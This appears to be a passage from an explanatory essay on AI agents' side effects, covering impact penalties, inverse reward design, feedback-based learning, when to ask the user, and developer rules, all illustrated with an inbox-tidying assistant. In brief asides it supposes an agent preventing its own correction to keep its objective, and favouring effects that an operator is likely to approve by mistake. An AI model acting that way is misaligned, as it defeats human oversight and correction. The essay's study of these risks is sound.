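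Suppose the assistant can either delete or archive the owner's old mail, and there is an 80% chance she wants it gone for good and a 20% chance she wants it kept. Over 100 days, each day the mail is as she wants it is worth 1 point. If the assistant deletes the mail at once, it can expect 80 points. If it archives the mail and she explains what she wants after ten days, it can expect 0.2 points a day for ten days and 1 point a day for the other 90, or 92 in total. Archiving scores higher because the assistant can still delete archived mail but can't restore deleted mail.

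The assistant therefore avoids the irreversible deletion, even though she probably wants it and the assistant is not penalised for side effects. If she takes more than 25 days to explain, deleting at once is better.

In general, the agent's expected total has two parts:

E[Σ γⁱR̄(sᵢ)] + E[γᵗV̄(sₜ)]

Here t is the step at which the user reveals the objective, and the sum covers the steps before it. R̄ is the average of the possible rewards, and V̄(s) is the average, over the possible objectives, of the most reward the agent could collect from state s. Before step t, the agent has to balance doing well on average against staying able to do well later.

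If the user has the same chance p of revealing the objective at every step, the agent can treat the problem as an ordinary task with reward (1 − p)R̄(s) + pV̄(s) in each state and discount factor (1 − p)γ. Dividing that reward by 1 − p puts a weight of p/(1 − p) on keeping options open. The weight is about 0.01 if p is 1% and 1 if p is 50%. A designer who can estimate how soon corrections will come can therefore calculate the weight instead of searching for it.

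The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the agent sees the whole state of a finite world and knows the correct probability of each objective. It also assumes that the user reveals the complete objective in one step, at a time that doesn't depend on what the agent does. In practice, an owner may not discover that she needed her lease until she moves out. The agent may also be able to prevent a correction so that it can keep pursuing its present objective, a danger that Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

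The result also supports existing impact penalties less than it may seem to. Turner and colleagues rewrite the formula to include a baseline, but the baseline subtracts the same amount from every plan, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. The formula also rewards gains in ability, which attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises. Krakovna and colleagues' bonus for later tasks is roughly a special case of the formula, and without a baseline policy that bonus led an agent to take a customer's sushi.

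#### Tests in two small worlds

Turner and colleagues compared an AUP agent with a plain agent in two gridworlds, Options and Damage. In Options, the plain agent could reach its goal quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be stuck. In Damage, the agent could bump into a person pacing back and forth. After ten steps, the researchers scored each agent by the most it could still achieve on an objective it had not seen before.

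| Objective revealed after ten steps | AUP agent's average lead in Options | AUP agent's average lead in Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random objectives | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

The AUP agent lost very little when the researchers reversed the intended objective, because it could still push the crate or bump into the person afterwards. On random objectives, where no agent could score more than about 250, it did better than the plain agent 78% of the time in Options and 49% in Damage. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

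Another penalty discouraged gains in ability and, taken literally, rewarded losses. The agent with this penalty behaved exactly like the AUP agent in both worlds, so we can't tell from these tests which form of penalty is right.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

An agent can also use what its user did specify to work out what she left open. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favours dirt over grass. The robot later meets lava, which her reward doesn't penalise because she never thought of it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into the lava.

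*Inverse reward design* treats Alice's reward as evidence of what she wanted in the places she had in mind. It assumes that she probably chose a reward that produced good behaviour there. Formally, if the true reward is w, the probability that she would write the reward v is proportional to

exp(β × the true reward, under w, of the behaviour that v produces in training)

where β measures how good she is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from v to the rewards she might have meant. Since the training area had no lava, a reward that penalised lava heavily would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote. The robot therefore has no reason to think that she was indifferent to lava.

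A robot that is unsure whether lava is harmful may still cross it. Suppose a short cut crosses two squares of lava and saves the robot four steps, each of which would reduce its reward by 0.1. The robot thinks each square of lava is equally likely to be worth −1, 0 or 1. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case. In the worst case, the lava reduces the reward by 2 and skipping the four steps saves only 0.4, so the robot goes around.

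In simulations, robots using this method entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method worked even when the robot had no lava detector and only raw sensor readings made up of 50 numbers. It did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then found it harder to identify rewards on the raw readings that matched the behaviour Alice wanted, and it also had to work out how uncertain to be about those rewards.

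A robot that plans for the worst case still needs something like a baseline to compare uncertain rewards against. If the baseline is the starting state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The researchers got the best results by comparing each plan with typical behaviour in training. The method also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates the robot considers, and that the robot knows which situations Alice had in mind.

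Suppose the inbox owner writes "delete anything over a year old" while looking at a screen full of newsletters. Her instruction is good evidence of what she wants done with newsletters, but almost no evidence of what she wants done with a lease. An assistant that plans for the worst case would keep the lease, but it would also keep every other unfamiliar kind of message, including any she would want deleted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

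### Learning from approval and correction

People can also tell an agent about side effects after it has started work. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) describe a robot that pushes a box across a room as fast as it can. Its model of the room includes distances but not the fact that the box dirties the rug. The robot uses feedback to learn a penalty for dirtying the rug, and keeps this penalty separate from its reward for the task.

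The user sets a *slack*, which is how much worse the robot may do on its task to avoid side effects. If the fastest route takes 20 minutes and the fastest route that keeps the rug clean takes 23, the robot needs a slack of three minutes to keep the rug clean. If the clean route took 200 minutes, the user might prefer to let the rug get dirty. Like an impact budget, a slack is in units that the user understands.

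The researchers simulated several kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects single actions | It is hard to judge an action in isolation |
| Correction | Watches the agent, stops it and gives a better action | The person has to watch all the time |
| Demonstration | Does the whole task a few times | The agent learns nothing about situations that the person never enters |
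| Exploration | Lets the agent try things in a simulator | Someone has to specify the penalties in the simulator |

Corrections needed the fewest samples. Asking for approval of randomly chosen actions also greatly reduced side effects after about 500 questions, in worlds of only 15 by 15 squares. At ten seconds per answer, 500 questions would take a person about 83 minutes, and 7,000, the most asked in the experiments, would take more than 19 hours.

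Simple approval also works poorly when some damage is unavoidable, because if the person rejects every harmful action, the agent can't tell which one is least bad. The agent also can't learn about something it doesn't perceive. When the researchers removed the type of floor from the robot's description of the room, feedback about the rug was much less useful. An assistant that sees only senders and dates would similarly struggle to learn that leases matter.

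This kind of feedback suits damage that people can tolerate while the agent learns, and Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude catastrophic side effects from the method. They also propose changing the surroundings instead of the agent, for example by moving the rug. The inbox owner could move her contracts to a folder that the assistant can't open. This would work even if the assistant ignored her instructions, but it would protect only the contracts she remembered to move.

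### When a question is worth its cost

An agent could avoid asking most questions by first looking for a plan that doesn't need an answer. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent assumes it may not change anything it is unsure about. If it can still finish the task, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks which of a few carefully chosen things it may change.

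Whether a question is worth asking depends on the chance p that the agent's best guess is wrong, the cost L of a wrong guess, and the cost c of the interruption. If the user's answer would prevent the mistake, the agent should ask when

p × L > c

Suppose each question takes two minutes of the owner's time.

| What the assistant wants to do | Chance it is wrong | Cost of a mistake | Expected loss | Ask? |
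|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one newsletter | 5% | 1 minute | 0.05 minutes | No |
| Delete what looks like an expired lease | 2% | 300 minutes | 6 minutes | Yes |
| Archive the same lease | 2% | 5 minutes | 0.1 minutes | No |
| Delete 500 newsletters | 5% each | 1 minute each | 25 minutes | Yes, once for all of them |

Instead of asking a question, the assistant can often choose an action that is easier to undo, as it does when it archives the lease. It can also group similar decisions into one question. At two minutes per question, asking about all 9,000 messages separately would take the owner 300 hours, but a single question could cover 500 newsletters.

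The calculation depends on the assistant's estimate of p. If the assistant mistakes the lease for a newsletter with complete certainty, it will never ask. The calculation also assumes that the owner reads the question. If she reads one request in ten and approves the rest automatically, asking about the lease prevents only 0.6 minutes of the six-minute expected loss. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could lead users into this habit. OpenAI presents this as a design principle, not a measured effect.

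Evidence from current agents suggests that asking too little is a bigger problem than asking too much. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user before finishing went out of scope less often, and Reddit users complained much more about agents that failed to ask than about unnecessary questions. But supervision can also take too much time. One Reddit user quoted by Mittal and colleagues was checking most of an agent's actions and said this took several times longer than doing the work without the agent.

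An impact measure could help an agent choose which questions to ask its operator. Lindner and colleagues suggested using a high impact value as a signal to get feedback. A fuller version would have the agent list every large effect of its plan, in order of size, and let the operator decide which ones are acceptable. The measure would then not have to separate wanted effects from unwanted ones. If an AI had found a cure for cancer, its list would include a larger population and lower hospital incomes, and the operator could accept both.

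However, the measure must still rank the important effects near the top. A measure that counts messages would rank 300 archived newsletters above one deleted lease, and one that gives every action the same maximum score would make the ranking useless. A capable agent might also favour effects that the operator is likely to approve by mistake.

### Developers' standing rules

A developer can decide some of these cases in advance with rules for all its models. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it expects a model to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. The Model Spec explains how, and the details here come from its October 2025 edition, which OpenAI revised that December.

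The assistant and the user have to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the assistant may try to achieve, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost. Every scope must include a time after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope. The assistant needs permission to create subagents, which must keep to the same scope. The assistant may not leave the scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

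These rules are quite precise about duration and coverage, but less so about impact. The suggested record has no separate field for how much the assistant may change, so a limit such as "at most 200 messages" would have to go in the space for additional details. OpenAI explains "side effects" mainly through examples, such as sending emails, deleting files and even generating text, which may use up the user's time and money. Almost any action has some side effect in this sense, so a lot depends on whether the action is "proportionate", which the Spec leaves to judgement.

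The Spec also doesn't define "easily reversible", but it adds a useful preference for actions the assistant can undo over ones the user would have to undo. Before an irreversible step, the assistant should consider making a backup or doing a trial run. The rules on side effects don't specify a baseline or a weight.

One of OpenAI's examples is close to the owner's request. A user asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to show a list before unsubscribing, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. This is cautious, since the user explicitly asked for deletion. The Spec also tells the assistant to avoid trivial questions and to assume users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. Under the earlier calculation, it is easily worth asking one question about hundreds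 of emails, but not a separate question about each.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on the model's judgement and less on a recorded scope. Anthropic wants Claude to be especially careful before a potentially destructive action, because that is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. Because waiting for people can waste a lot of time, Anthropic also wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question while making choices that are clear and reversible. This is close to comparing p × L with c, except that Claude has to judge all three quantities, as well as what counts as destructive.

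The inbox owner can compare a recorded scope with what the assistant did, but the scope may not cover something the assistant finds later. An assistant that uses judgement can handle the new case, but she can't check that judgement in advance. Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes, and OpenAI states that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### Rewriting the inbox instruction

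The owner could replace "tidy my inbox slowly, without changing much" with the following instruction.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Archive newsletters and shop promotions that are more than a year old. Count messages, not commands. |
| Baseline | Work only on messages that were in my inbox at 9 a.m. on Monday. Leave new mail alone, and don't undo anything I change. |
| Limit | Archive at most 200 messages a day. Don't delete anything, unsubscribe from anything, create filters or email anyone except me. |
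| Coverage | The limits apply to the total for you and any other program that you start or instruct. |
| Stopping point | Stop at 5 p.m. on Friday, or earlier if there are no such messages left. Don't rush to finish. |
| When to ask | Send me a list every evening, grouped by sender. Put anything you are unsure about at the top, and leave it where it is until I answer. |

"Slowly" now means 200 messages a day, which she thinks she can check in an evening. "Without changing much" means the assistant can move at most 1,000 messages in total between Monday and Friday and can't delete any. The baseline excludes her own changes and new mail from the task, so the assistant has no reason to restore Monday's inbox.

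The assistant could satisfy this instruction by archiving one newsletter a day, because she has set a maximum but no minimum. The inbox would be no tidier. If she required at least 150 messages a day, the assistant might archive doubtful ones to reach the number. She could more safely ask it for an explanation on any day when it archives fewer than 150. Even at the maximum rate, it would leave 8,000 of the 9,000 messages in the inbox, which she may not consider tidy.

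The assistant could keep to every limit and the lease could still go missing from the inbox. Suppose her letting agency sent it two years ago from the address it uses for newsletters, with an unsubscribe link at the bottom. The assistant is sure the message is a newsletter and archives it without asking. That evening's list includes the lease among 12 messages from the agency, and she doesn't notice it.

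She could add "leave anything with an attachment", but that wouldn't help if the agency had sent a link to the lease instead of a file. Because the assistant could only archive messages, she can still find the lease by searching.
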